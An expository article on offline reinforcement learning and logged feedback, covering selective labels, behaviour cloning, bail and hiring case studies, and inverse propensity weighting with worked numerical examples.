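# Learning values from logged human decisions: offline reinforcement learning and logged feedback

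## What a log of human decisions contains

Offline reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make decisions from records of past ones, without running new trials. Related methods use such records to imitate experts, forecast how a decision will turn out, or adjust a search engine or news site to its users' clicks. The records often exist already because hospitals, banks, courts and employers routinely keep them. In this literature, a log is a fixed record of situations, the actions taken in them and, in some cases, what followed or how someone reacted.

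### One firm's hiring records

Hiring supplies a convenient example. Li, Raymond and Bergman (2024), in *Hiring as Exploration*, studied the records of a large American company that received 88,666 applications for analyst and consulting jobs between January 2016 and April 2019. Recruiters who never met the applicants read what each had submitted online and rejected about 95 percent. The rest went on to interviews, roughly one in ten of which ended in a hire. For a small number of the people it hired, the firm also had performance ratings and promotions. Four invented rows show the shape of such a log:

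| Applicant | Résumé as stored | Interviewed | Hired | Rating after a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | economics degree, internship | yes | yes | 4 out of 5 |
| B | statistics degree, no internship | yes | no | |
| C | theatre degree, programming course | no | | |
| D | economics degree, internship | no | | |

The situation is the stored résumé, and the action is to interview or reject the applicant. A policy gives the probability of each action in each situation. The logging policy, often called the behaviour policy, is the one that produced the actions in the log. Here it is the combined habits of the firm's recruiters, who varied in leniency. The firm assigned applicants to recruiters at random, and a recruiter at the 75th percentile of leniency passed 50 percent more applicants than one at the 25th. This is one reason A and D could get different decisions despite having identical stored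 résumés.

Suppose recruiters interview one in twenty applicants with that résumé. The propensity of a recorded action is the logging policy's probability of choosing it, so it is 0.05 for A's interview and 0.95 for D's rejection. Recruiters don't record these probabilities, so Li and colleagues had to estimate them by training a model to predict from the stored information who would get an interview.

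A reward is a number that scores an action or outcome, and the learner tries to increase it. Li and colleagues gave an interview a reward of one if it would lead to a hire and zero if not, minus the cost of holding the interview, and gave a rejection a reward of zero. With enough performance ratings, they could have used those as the reward instead, and the learner would then have learned something different from the same log.

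For each applicant, the firm learns the result of the action it took but not what the alternative would have led to. This is called bandit feedback, after the one-armed bandit, or slot machine, because a gambler sees only what the chosen lever pays. In hiring, the gap is also one-sided, because only an interview leads to a result. Outcomes that are recorded only for the cases the decision-maker selected are called selective labels. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues named this pattern in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), using bail as their example, since a court finds out whether a defendant would fail to appear only if a judge releases that defendant.

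D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes a practical consequence of this lopsidedness from a consulting job at a small-loans company. When a human officer had granted a loan that a program would have refused, the repayment data showed which decision was right. When the officer had refused a loan that the program would have granted, there was no repayment data, so the log couldn't be used to check the program's decision. Variation among officers helps somewhat. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) starts from the observation that a person left without a label by one decision-maker might have received one from another.

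Coverage is the extent to which the log contains the actions that a new policy would take. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (Jiang and Xie, 2025) gives a minimal version, which requires the logging policy's probability of taking action a in situation s, π_D(a | s), to be above zero wherever the new policy's probability, π(a | s), is. If recruiters have never interviewed a theatre graduate, any policy that would interview one fails this condition, and more years of the same recruiting would not change that. Coverage also comes in degrees. Li and colleagues imagine an algorithm that would pick fifty theatre graduates when the recruiters had interviewed only five. An estimate from five cases is imprecise, but it is right on average if the recruiters did not choose those five for some quality that the log omits.

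### Three kinds of log

The simplest log contains only decisions, which in the table means everything up to the "interviewed" column. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025), a survey of programs that learn by imitation, defines the usual dataset as pairs of a situation and the action that an "expert" took in it, sometimes with the next situation. Such a log contains no rewards and no record of how close each decision was. If a driver at a crossroads was 80 percent inclined to turn right, the log contains only "right". In the hiring log, C's entry would be the same whether C narrowly missed an interview or had no chance of one. Nobody can tell from the pairs alone whether the expert was really an expert.

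Other logs join decisions to later outcomes, as when a bank stores its loan approvals together with the repayments. These logs can be used to assess how well the decisions worked, within the limits that selective labels impose. But they can omit things the decision-maker noticed. A factor missing from the log that influenced both the action and the result is called an unmeasured confounder. *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2026) explains that, with such a factor, the pattern in past data between actions and rewards no longer matches the effect of taking the action. Suppose that loan officers approve people with a thin credit history only when they seem dependable in conversation. The log will then show thin-history borrowers repaying well, but using a program that lends to all of them will lead to more defaults than the log suggests.

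How serious this is depends on the setting. Li and colleagues argue that it was probably minor in theirs, because the recruiters saw little that the researchers didn't also have. One exception was that recruiters could read a university's name, while the dataset held only its rank and region. Loan officers who meet their applicants have far more information that the log doesn't record.

The remaining kind of log stores a system's outputs together with human reactions, so the person in it judges the action rather than choosing it. *Counterfactual Risk Minimization* (Swaminathan and Joachims, 2015) sets out the standard form, in which each entry holds an input x, the system's output y, a score δ for the reaction and the propensity p. On a news site, x might describe the reader, y the list of articles on the screen, and δ how many of them the reader opened. Because the system is a machine, it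 can record the exact value of p when it chooses the list, which human recruiters cannot do. Some operators also add a little randomness to the system's choices so that the log will cover more alternatives.

Swaminathan and Joachims call such data biased and incomplete. Outputs that the old system favoured appear too often, and the log contains no reactions to outputs the system did not show. Ordinary supervised learning avoids this problem because each example comes with the correct answer, which can be used to score every possible output. The log also doesn't record what a reaction meant. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) points out that a person may click on a link without benefiting from it and without the click reflecting their values.

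### Four uses of the same record

The simplest use of a log is to repeat the decisions in it. Behaviour cloning trains a learner to predict the recorded action in each situation and then take it. It needs no outcomes, so at the hiring firm it could use every application, including the rejected ones. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis stress that such a learner is generally not designed to outperform its expert. Its appeal is that it can act without the expert present and respond to situations that are similar, but not identical, to the recorded ones.

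A model can instead be trained to predict outcomes. Li and colleagues trained one to estimate whether an applicant would be hired if interviewed, but they could use data only from the few thousand people the firm had interviewed. Some vendors get around this shortage by labeling every rejected applicant a failure. Li and colleagues don't, because that confuses the recruiter's decision with the quality of that decision. Their model ranked an interviewee the firm hired above one it did not hire only 64 percent of the time.

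Even so, copying recruiters' choices and predicting who would be hired gave very different results in this log. Among interviewed applicants, the estimated likelihood that a recruiter would pick someone had almost no relation to whether the firm later hired that person. This comparison could be unfair to recruiters, because they may contribute mainly by rejecting hopeless cases before the interview. But when Li and colleagues reweighted the interviewed cases to represent the whole applicant pool, they estimated that the firm would hire 32 percent of the people their predictive model selected and 10 percent of those recruiters selected, so a learner that faithfully copied the recruiters would also have had a 10 percent hiring rate.

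A more ambitious use is to infer the goal behind the decisions. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis distinguish how an expert acts from why. Inverse reinforcement learning, the main method of this type, searches for a reward function that would explain the recorded behaviour, then trains a policy to pursue that reward, perhaps in circumstances the expert never met. If recruiters keep choosing people with internships, the inferred reward might be for experience or equally for internships themselves. Choosing between such readings is a serious difficulty for the whole approach.

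Finally, one can search the log for a policy that earns more of the recorded reward than the logging policy did. For single decisions this is learning from logged bandit feedback. For sequences, in which one action changes the situations that come later, it is offline reinforcement learning. The quantity to raise is then the expected total

J(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …],

where r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps under policy π, and γ, a number between zero and one, makes distant rewards count for less. Prudencio, Maximo and Colombini (2022), in *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning*, explain how a learner could surpass the people who supplied its data. It can keep the good decisions and drop the bad ones, and it can join the good opening of one episode to the good ending of another, even if no recorded episode was good throughout. Telling good decisions from lucky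 ones is the hard part.

### Why learn from records at all

Reinforcement learning usually proceeds online, meaning that the program acts, observes the result, adjusts its policy and acts again. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) describes the resulting tension between exploration, which means trying actions to find out about them, and exploitation, which means using what is already known. An offline learner does not face this choice, because it receives a static dataset and has no further contact with the world until training is over. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) reserves the term "offline" for learning with no new data, because "off-policy" methods often gather new data alongside the old and "batch" methods sometimes do too.

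The case for learning from logs is strongest when a program makes decisions about people. Jiang and Xie observe that nobody has an accurate simulator of patients, students or customers. A program learning online would therefore have to try out decisions on real people, and its worst decisions would come early, before it had learned much. A hiring program that learned this way would start by rejecting applicants more or less arbitrarily. Learning from a log of normal operations avoids this, because the firm can collect the log without changing how it decides.

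Cost and scale are also reasons to learn from logs. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020) note in *Offline Reinforcement Learning* that each new trial is expensive in robotics and education, and that progress in image and speech recognition relied on large datasets, which online learners can hardly collect again after every change of policy. A website can also screen many candidate systems using one log, whereas a live comparison would require showing each system to users.

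A learner that has only a log cannot correct its mistakes by trying actions. An online learner that overrates an action will try it, get a worse result than it predicted, and adjust its estimate. Offline, the same error can remain until the policy is in use. Prudencio and colleagues report that methods that rely on such corrections often fail when they have only a fixed dataset.

### Two questions about any log

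In reinforcement learning, the reward defines what the learner should achieve, and the algorithm finds a way to achieve it. Intended values are what the people a system serves, or those who build it, want it to pursue, which can differ from what the record shows them doing. Nothing in the algorithm guarantees that the reward matches these values.

Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, distinguishes six things that one might want a system to follow: a person's instructions, the intentions behind them, the preferences revealed by behaviour, the preferences the person would have if rational and well informed, the person's interests, and moral values. A log of choices bears most directly on revealed preferences. Gabriel argues that no amount of such data can settle what a system ought to do, because people can be wrong in what they do and believe. *Beyond Preferences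 in AI Alignment* (2024) takes a more constructive view of preferences, arguing that people construct them from values, norms and reasons, so they are informative about values without being the proper target. The two positions are compatible, and together they imply that a log is evidence about values, though one has to establish how good that evidence is in each case.

Any attempt to learn from a log therefore faces two questions. The first is statistical, about what would have happened under choices that nobody recorded. The second is about values, and whether the recorded signal reflects what people want. Answering one does not answer the other. If the hiring firm interviewed applicants at random for a year, it would fill in the missing labels and could estimate quite well whom its managers would hire from any group, but it would still not know whether they hire the right people. Li and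 colleagues acknowledge that their measure of quality rests on managers' discretion, which may itself be biased, so they present their results as improvements by the firm's own standard. A firm might care more about finding a few exceptional employees, or about avoiding ones who make their colleagues miserable, and "hired" is a poor measure of either. Conversely, a firm could choose the right measure of a good employee and have no record of it for the 95 percent of applicants it never met.

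## Copying past decisions

Behaviour cloning tries to give the recorded actions the highest possible probability. *Understanding Adversarial Imitation Learning in Small Sample Regime* (2022) writes the objective as

max over π of Σ log π(a | s),

where the sum runs over every pair of situation s and action a in the log. The formula comes from asking which policy would make the whole record most probable. That probability also depends on how each situation leads to the next, but this part is the same for every candidate policy and drops out. The learner therefore needs no model of how the world responds to its actions.

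When the same situation recurs in the log, the best prediction for each decision is how often people made it. If recruiters interviewed one in twenty applicants with the same résumé, the clone gives an interview a probability of 0.05, whether the ones interviewed were promising or just had a lenient recruiter. Real résumés are rarely identical, so the learner fits a function that treats similar résumés similarly. For a résumé unlike any in the log, the objective doesn't determine the answer, which depends on how the function extrapolates.

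The outcome depends on how an operator uses these probabilities. Choosing actions at random according to them reproduces the recruiters' inconsistency, so one in twenty applicants with that résumé gets an interview for no visible reason. Always taking the more likely action removes the inconsistency but rejects everyone with that résumé. An operator can also rank applicants by their probability of an interview and interview those at the top first.

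Copying past decisions doesn't require the recorded person to be good at making them. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) sets out the standard theory, in which the learner tries to perform about as well as an "expert" on a reward it never observes. The "expert" can be any policy.

### Random error and shared error

A clone can still do better than the people it copies. Suppose three reviewers assess the same application, and each independently errs 30 percent of the time. All three are right with probability 0.7³ = 0.343, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441, so the majority is right 78.4 percent of the time. With eleven reviewers, the majority is right 92 percent of the time. A clone that always takes the most likely action behaves much like this majority, because it pools many people's decisions in similar cases.

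The calculation depends on the errors being independent. Suppose instead that the reviewers share a prejudice against theatre graduates, and each wrongly rejects a good one 80 percent of the time. A single reviewer is then right about such an applicant 20 percent of the time, and a majority of three is right only 10.4 percent of the time. Adding more reviewers brings the figure closer to zero. Averaging scores doesn't remove a milder shared bias either. If everyone scores these applicants five points too low, the average of a million scores will still be five points too low.

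Chess provides a clear example of the favourable case. *Transcendence* (2024) trained a model on games by players below a certain rating and found that it could play better than any of them. This happened only at a low "temperature", a setting that makes the model choose its most probable move nearly every time. The paper also proves that a model can outperform a single expert it learned from if that expert's mistakes are uniformly random.

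Psychologists had noticed the effect decades earlier, using simple equations. Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, set out conditions under which a model of a clinician's judgements would predict better than the clinician. The model may do better partly because it keeps the clinician's general approach and leaves out the inconsistency. But some of the gain seems to come from applying any sensible rule consistently, rather than from expertise that the model extracted from the clinician. Dawes (1972), in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor*, found that linear models with random weights also beat the judges. The weights were not wholly arbitrary, since Dawes coded each variable so that higher values pointed towards the outcome.

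### Bail decisions in New York

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) used the same log to compare a model of judges' decisions with a model of defendants' behavior. Soon after an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant will wait for trial at home or in jail. Under New York law, judges were supposed to consider only the risk that the defendant would fail to return to court. The data covered 758,027 defendants arrested in New York City between November 2008 and November 2013. Judges released 73.6 percent of those in the main analysis, and 15.2 percent of the people they released missed a court date.

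Both models used the defendant's current charge, criminal record (including earlier missed court dates) and age, but not race. One predicted whether a defendant would fail to appear in court, and could be trained only on defendants whom judges had released. The other was a behaviour clone that predicted whether a judge would release the defendant. Its training did not use data on what defendants did later.

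The judges' decisions often differed from what the first model predicted would be safe. Judges released 48.5 percent of the defendants it ranked in the riskiest 1 percent, and 56.3 percent of those released then missed a court date. This alone doesn't prove that the judges misjudged anyone, since they might have known the risk and thought jail was too harsh. We also can't tell from the log what the jailed defendants would have done if released.

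Differences in leniency helped with both problems. Within a given courthouse, month and day of the week, which judge heard a case was close to random, so lenient and strict judges saw similar defendants. The most lenient fifth of judges released 82.9 percent of their defendants. Kleinberg and colleagues started with the people these judges had released and asked whom a stricter judge should jail next. They knew how these people had behaved after release, so they didn't have to guess what jailing them would have prevented. They could then compare three ways of choosing the additional people to jail. The second most lenient fifth of judges detained a further 6.6 percent of defendants, which reduced missed court dates by 9.9 percent.

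| Who or what selects the additional people to jail | Extra detention needed for 9.9% fewer missed court dates | Fewer missed court dates from 6.6 points of extra detention |
|---|---|---|
| The stricter judges | 6.6 points | 9.9% |
| Model of the judges' decisions | 4.7 points | 13.4% |
| Model of the defendants' behaviour | 2.8 points | 20.1% |

In the middle row, behaviour cloning did better than the judges it copied, even though judges see a defendant's demeanour and hear things in court that never enter the data. This suggests that the extra information mostly misled them. Pooling many judges could have produced the same result, so Kleinberg and colleagues also built separate models of individual judges with at least 5,000 cases each. These also outperformed the actual judges, so a judge's departures from their own usual pattern seem to have been largely noise.

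The gap between the second and third rows is roughly the error that copying the judges' decisions could not fix. Kleinberg and colleagues conclude that judges gave too little weight to facts such as prior criminal record, and a model trained to predict their decisions would also underweight those facts.

The comparison would be unfair if the most lenient judges were unusually good at using information missing from the data to spot reliable people. A model trained only on their releases would then underestimate how often people released by stricter judges missed court, but the model's predictions were about right.

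A more ambitious simulation re-ranked every defendant by predicted risk. It cut missed court dates by 24.7 percent with the same share of defendants released, or the number of people in jail by 42 percent with the same number of missed dates. Both figures depend on guesses about how jailed defendants would have behaved if released, and both assume that judges would always follow the ranking. Under the harshest guess, that everyone jailed by the most lenient judges would have missed court, 58.3 percent of the reduction in missed dates remained. I put more weight on the comparison in the table, which needs no such guesses.

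Kleinberg and colleagues stress that judges may also have cared about other things, such as violent crime, racial equity, or whether a defendant has a job and children. The researchers could check the first two. Ranking defendants by the risk of missing court also reduced rearrests for violent crime by 15 percent, and holding the racial make-up of the jail population fixed reduced the gain very little. Employment and family circumstances were not in the data, so the evidence on these is indirect. In a 1981 experiment in Philadelphia, judges who received risk-based guidelines changed their decisions, which they would have had little reason to do if they were already achieving their own aims.

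Rambachan and Ludwig (2024), in *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*, applied a more forgiving test to the same judges, asking whether any combination of preferences and private information could make a judge's decisions consistent with accurate predictions. They found that no combination could do so for at least 20 percent of the 25 busiest judges. This result assumes that only certain facts, such as age or the severity of the charge, affect how much a judge minds jailing someone. Without such a restriction, any pattern of decisions is consistent with some set of preferences. The evidence that judges' decisions are noisy is therefore stronger than the evidence about how many judges make mistakes by their own standards.

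### Errors in long sequences

One bail decision has little effect on who appears in court next, but in driving, or in treating a patient over several weeks, each action changes the situation that follows. A clone's mistakes can therefore lead it into situations that the log doesn't contain. A log of competent driving, for instance, includes few recoveries from a skid.

*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives a worst-case calculation. Suppose a clone errs with probability ε at each of H steps and never recovers after its first error. The first error comes at step t with probability ε(1 − ε)^(t−1) and spoils the H − t + 1 steps from there on. The expected total is roughly εH²/2 spoiled steps when errors are rare. With a 1 percent error rate, a ten-step task loses about half a step on average, while a hundred-step task loses about 37, roughly seventy times as many.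 *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) established the general result that the clone's extra loss can grow with the square of the task's length.

A well-known remedy is to let the clone act and ask the expert what it should have done. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) presents a version called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. The current clone performs the task, the expert labels the situations it reaches, and the next clone trains on all the labels so far. If the expert could recover quickly from the clone's mistakes, the clone's shortfall relative to the expert grows only in proportion to the task's length. But DAgger needs an expert to label new situations, so it can't be used with only a log.

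Later work suggests that the quadratic result was too pessimistic for many logs. Foster and colleagues proved that when cloning uses the logarithmic objective given above, the learner's shortfall relative to the expert can grow only in proportion to the task's length, or not at all if the total reward stays within a fixed range. Their result requires that the learner's candidate policies include the expert's. The improvement also depends on using the same rule at every step, so that each step of a recording provides evidence about all the others. They found that questioning the expert during training brings no general improvement over cloning when the expert always acts the same way in the same situation. In tests on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, performance did not get worse as the tasks got longer.

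Steering angles and joint movements can be much harder to copy than choices from a list. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) constructed control problems in which error grows exponentially with the length of the task for any smooth policy without elaborate randomness. This happens even when the physical system naturally damps disturbances, and offline reinforcement learning doesn't prevent it. These are worst cases, so they don't contradict the walking-robot result. The same paper found that the problem eases when the policy commits to several actions at a time, or when the demonstrations cover a wide enough range of situations. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) develops both remedies. Someone working from an existing log can't apply the second,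 because the range of situations in the log is already fixed.

### Copying the wrong cue

A clone can also predict the recorded actions very well while relying on the wrong information. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a car with a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. A clone that sees the dashboard can learn to brake when the light is on, which predicts the human driver's actions well because the light stays on for as long as the driver is braking. But when the clone is driving, nobody presses the brake to turn the light on, so the clone never brakes. If the dashboard is hidden during training, the clone has to learn to brake from what it sees on the road.

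The symptom is that extra information makes the clone worse. De Haan and colleagues trained clones on several games and control tasks, adding to some a display of the previous action. In the game Pong, the clones with the display predicted held-out expert moves more accurately and scored fewer points. They also point to an earlier driving experiment in a realistic video game, which compared a clone that knew the car's recent path with one that did not:

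| | Prediction error on recorded driving | Distance driven | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| With recent path | 0.834 | 144.92 | 6.49 |
| Without it | 0.989 | 268.95 | 3.38 |

The worse driver would have scored higher on the usual test of a predictive model, which is its accuracy on records held back from training. De Haan and colleagues propose training policies that rely on different subsets of the inputs, then using information from outside the log to find the right one, either by querying the expert or by trying the policies out.

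Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026) call this problem "a standing hazard" in *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, and note that each instance has so far needed either its own fix or burdensome questioning of the expert. They also report disagreement over whether some cases are better described as a shift in the situations the clone encounters. In their own case, a small module learned to correct a robot's main controller from a human operator's interventions. When the module received the controller's intended action as input, it learned to cancel that action and imitate the operator from scratch, for which it had far too little data. Withholding that input solved the problem.

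Institutional logs contain many similarly misleading clues. Suppose a hospital's records show whether each patient has signed a surgical consent form, which happens after the surgeon recommends an operation. A model trained to copy the surgeons could predict their decisions almost perfectly from the form, but the model would be useless for deciding which new patients need an operation.

### Discrimination in selection systems

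St George's Hospital Medical School in London provides an early and unusually clear case of copied bias, which Lowry and Macpherson described in the *British Medical Journal* in 1988 after an inquiry by Britain's Commission for Racial Equality. A member of staff had written a program to do the first screening of applicants and had adjusted it until, by 1982, it agreed with the human selection panel 90 to 95 percent of the time. The program gave lower scores to women and to people whose names suggested that they were not European, and up to 60 applicants a year may have missed an interview as a result. Although nobody used machine learning, the standard of success was the same as in behaviour cloning, agreement with human decisions. The bias was already present in the panel's decisions, but it became much easier to prove once it was written down as a set of scores.

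The evidence about Amazon's recruiting tool is thinner. Reuters reported in October 2018, citing unnamed people familiar with the project, that an Amazon team had begun building software in 2014 to rate job applicants. The software learned from résumés the company had received over ten years, mostly from men. It marked down résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges. Engineers corrected for those terms but couldn't be sure the software wouldn't start using others, and Amazon disbanded the team by early 2017. Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates. Reuters didn't report exactly what the software learned to predict. If it learned to predict past hiring decisions, this was behaviour cloning. If it only looked for résumés similar to those Amazon had already received, it could have produced the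 same result because few of them came from women, even if no recruiter had rejected a woman unfairly.

The court record doesn't yet support grouping *Mobley v. Workday* with these two cases, though it often appears alongside them. Workday sells software that employers use to screen applicants. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through it without receiving an offer. According to Labor and Employment Law Insights (2025), the court dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination in July 2024 but allowed claims of disparate impact, meaning that a practice disproportionately harms a protected group, whatever its purpose. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) reported that in May 2025 the court let the age claim proceed on behalf of applicants nationwide aged 40 or over,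 noting that the legal standard at that stage was low.

Workday argued in January 2026 that the federal age law doesn't protect job applicants from disparate impact, but the judge disagreed, according to HR Dive. In June 2026 the judge let some claims under California law go ahead, as People of Color in Tech's *California Judge Allows Discrimination Claims To Proceed* (2026) reported. Workday had argued that this law doesn't cover its screening of people outside California for jobs outside the state, but the judge held that the company could face claims over conduct at its California headquarters. Allegations including biased training data helped the suit survive, according to AI Law Wiki's *Mobley v Workday Inc*. The judge did not find in any of these rulings that the software discriminated, or that it learned to do so from past decisions.

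In all such cases, leaving sex or race out of the data offers limited protection, because names, colleges and clubs can serve as proxies for them. There are some mathematical results on how much of this kind of bias a learner must inherit.

### Predicting people in general

Cloning is usually applied to one task, but Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) applied it to psychology experiments in general in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. They collected more than ten million choices by over 60,000 participants in 160 experiments, wrote out each session as text, and trained Meta's language model Llama 3.1 to predict what participants chose. They called the result Centaur. Training scored only its predictions of the participants' choices, so the objective was essentially the one at the start of this section.

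In nearly every experiment, Centaur predicted the choices of people who were not in its training data better than specialised psychological models did. It also generalised to some changes to the experiments, such as a new cover story for a familiar task. This is good evidence that one model can learn regularities in human choice that hold across many tasks, and it weakens the objection that a clone can only memorise a narrow routine.

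But the objective rewards Centaur equally for predicting a lapse of attention and a careful decision. Psychologists design many experiments to bring out errors, such as chasing a recent win or misjudging a probability, and a participant who had the error explained might well want to take the choice back. The training data include the choice but not any such second thoughts. The same difficulty arises in practice with the New York judges. A model may correctly predict that a judge will release someone who is very likely to miss court, but a judge who wanted only to prevent missed court dates would have reason to reject that prediction as advice.

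## Estimating untried choices from logged bandit feedback

Anyone who wants to improve on recorded decisions, rather than copy them, has to estimate how well other decisions would have worked. Off-policy evaluation estimates the results of one policy from a log that another policy produced. The simplest methods deal with single decisions, such as which advertisement to show a visitor, and assume that one choice doesn't affect later situations.

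### Inverse propensity weighting

Suppose a website shows each visitor either option A or option B and counts a click as a success. It picks A with probability 0.8 and B with probability 0.2. After 1,000 visits the log contains:

| Option | Propensity | Records | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 800 | 400 |
| B | 0.2 | 200 | 140 |

The raw success rate is 540 out of 1,000, or 0.54. This is the rate for the mix of A and B the site used, but its operators want to know what would happen if it always showed B.

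The value of a policy π is its expected reward,

V(π) = E[Σ π(a | x) q(x, a)],

where the sum runs over the actions a, the expectation is over situations x, and q(x, a) is the average reward of action a in situation x. The site can't average over π's actions, because the actions in the log came from the logging policy, π₀. But it can multiply and divide each term by π₀(a | x), which changes nothing as long as π₀ is above zero wherever π is:

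V(π) = E[Σ π₀(a | x) · (π(a | x) / π₀(a | x)) · q(x, a)].

This is now an average over the logging policy's own actions, with each reward multiplied by a weight, w = π(a | x) / π₀(a | x). Replacing the expectation with an average over the n records gives the estimate

V̂(π) = (1/n) Σ rᵢ π(aᵢ | xᵢ) / pᵢ,

where rᵢ is the recorded reward and pᵢ the recorded propensity. This is inverse propensity weighting.

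Under "always B", each B record has a weight of 1/0.2 = 5 and each A record has a weight of zero, so the estimate is 140 × 5 / 1,000 = 0.70. In effect, each visitor who saw B also represents four who could have seen it but saw A. We can use the same log to evaluate other policies. If the site showed each option half the time, the weights would be 0.625 for A and 2.5 for B, and the estimate would be 0.60.

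In this example, dividing 140 by 200 would have given the same answer for B. Weighting matters when propensities depend on the situation. Suppose half the visitors are regulars, who see B 30 percent of the time, and half are newcomers, who see it 10 percent of the time. The log would then have 150 B records from regulars and 50 from newcomers. If 120 of the regulars and 20 of the newcomers shown B clicked, the totals would be the same as in the table, but the weighted estimate would be (120/0.3 + 20/0.1) / 1,000 = 0.60. The simple average of 0.70 is too high because it mostly reflects regulars, who click more.

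If the log covers the new policy's actions, inverse propensity weighting is unbiased, meaning its errors average out to zero over many possible logs.

### Large weights and their repairs

An estimate that is right on average can still be far off in any one log. Suppose the site shows B with a propensity of only 0.01, and the 1,000 records include 10 for B, of which 7 are successes. Each B record has a weight of 100, so the estimate is again 7 × 100 / 1,000 = 0.70. One more success would raise it to 0.80, and one fewer would lower it to 0.60. The number of B records also varies by chance. If the site happened to show B 15 times, with 11 successes, the estimate would be 1.10, which is impossible for a success rate. If B's true rate is 0.7, the standard deviation of the estimate is about 0.26, compared with 0.055 when the propensity was 0.2.

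Propensities in real systems can be much smaller than this. A shop that displays an ordered list of 5 products from a catalog of 100 has about nine billion possible displays, and the old system may be very unlikely to choose any particular one.

Statisticians have several repairs for large weights. Here is what each would do to the two versions of the example:

| Method | 7 successes in 10 B records | 11 successes in 15 B records |
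|---|---|---|
| Plain weighting | 0.70 | 1.10 |
| Weights clipped at 20 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| Self-normalised | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| Doubly robust, with a predicted rate of 0.6 for B | 0.70 | 0.80 |

Clipping replaces every weight above a limit M with M. With M = 20, one extra success moves the estimate by only 0.02, but the estimate is far too low. When rewards can't be negative, clipping always biases the estimate downward. In *Offline A/B testing for Recommender Systems*, Gilotte, Calauzènes and colleagues (2018) point out that the error is small only if the new policy does badly on the actions it takes much more often than the old one, a condition that conflicts with the aim of improving on the old policy. For one system at the advertising company Criteo, they calculated the limits needed to detect a 1 percent change in performance. Keeping the variance low enough required a limit below 100, but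 guaranteeing a small enough bias required one above 10²³.

Self-normalisation divides the weighted rewards by the sum of the weights instead of by the number of records. This corrects for chance variation in the number of B records, such as having 15 instead of 10, and keeps the estimate within the range of the rewards. With only ten observations of B, one success more or less still moves the estimate by 0.1. Self-normalisation also introduces a bias, which shrinks as the log grows. Voloshin, Le and colleagues, in *Empirical Study of Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, compared 33 methods in eight simulated environments with sequences of decisions. They found that self-normalised weighting tended to be more accurate than the unbiased version, but that no method was consistently the best.

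Subtracting a fixed baseline β from the rewards before weighting them can do better still. The estimate becomes

β + (1/n) Σ wᵢ(rᵢ − β).

Jeunen and Gupta (2026), in *Additive Control Variates Dominate Self-Normalisation in Off-Policy Evaluation*, proved that in a large log, self-normalisation behaves like this formula with β equal to the new policy's value. That β usually doesn't minimise the estimate's variance, so the best β gives a smaller error. They still consider self-normalisation a stable default for very small logs.

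A doubly robust estimate adds a model, q̂, that predicts the reward of each action:

(1/n) Σ [Σ π(a | xᵢ) q̂(xᵢ, a) + wᵢ(rᵢ − q̂(xᵢ, aᵢ))].

The inner sum over the actions a is the model's prediction for the new policy. The remaining term uses the recorded outcomes to correct that prediction. If the model predicts a success rate of 0.6 for B, the seven successes each exceed the prediction by 0.4 and the three failures each fall short by 0.6. The correction is 100 × (2.8 − 1.8) / 1,000 = 0.10, which brings the estimate to 0.70. With enough data, the method gives the right answer if either the propensities or the reward model is right, which explains the name.

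The extra model may not help much. When about one display in a thousand gets a click, even a perfect prediction of 0.001 gives almost no information about which displays will get one. Nearly all the noise therefore remains, and Gilotte and colleagues report that the doubly robust estimate is then very close to plain weighting. *Open Bandit Dataset and Pipeline* (Saito, Matsutani and colleagues, 2020) notes that a poor model can even make the estimate less accurate than plain weighting.

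### Choosing a policy by its estimate

A learner searches through a large number of policies for the one with the best estimate, and this creates a new problem. The policies with the noisiest estimates, which are those least like the logging policy, have the best chance of coming out on top by luck. Swaminathan and Joachims deal with this by penalising uncertain estimates, an approach they call counterfactual risk minimisation. The objective uses losses, so lower is better:

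minimise over h: (1/n) Σ uᵢ + λ √(Var(u) / n), with uᵢ = δᵢ · min{M, h(yᵢ | xᵢ) / pᵢ}.

Here h is a candidate policy, δᵢ is the loss recorded for output yᵢ, and M is the clipping limit. The average of the uᵢ is the clipped estimate of the policy's loss. The other term is a penalty, with strength λ, that grows when the weighted losses vary a lot from record to record, so a policy with a noisy estimate needs a lower average loss to be chosen. Swaminathan and Joachims derived this objective from an upper bound on the true loss that holds, with high probability, for all the candidate policies at once. Scoring each policy by such a cautious estimate is a form of pessimism.

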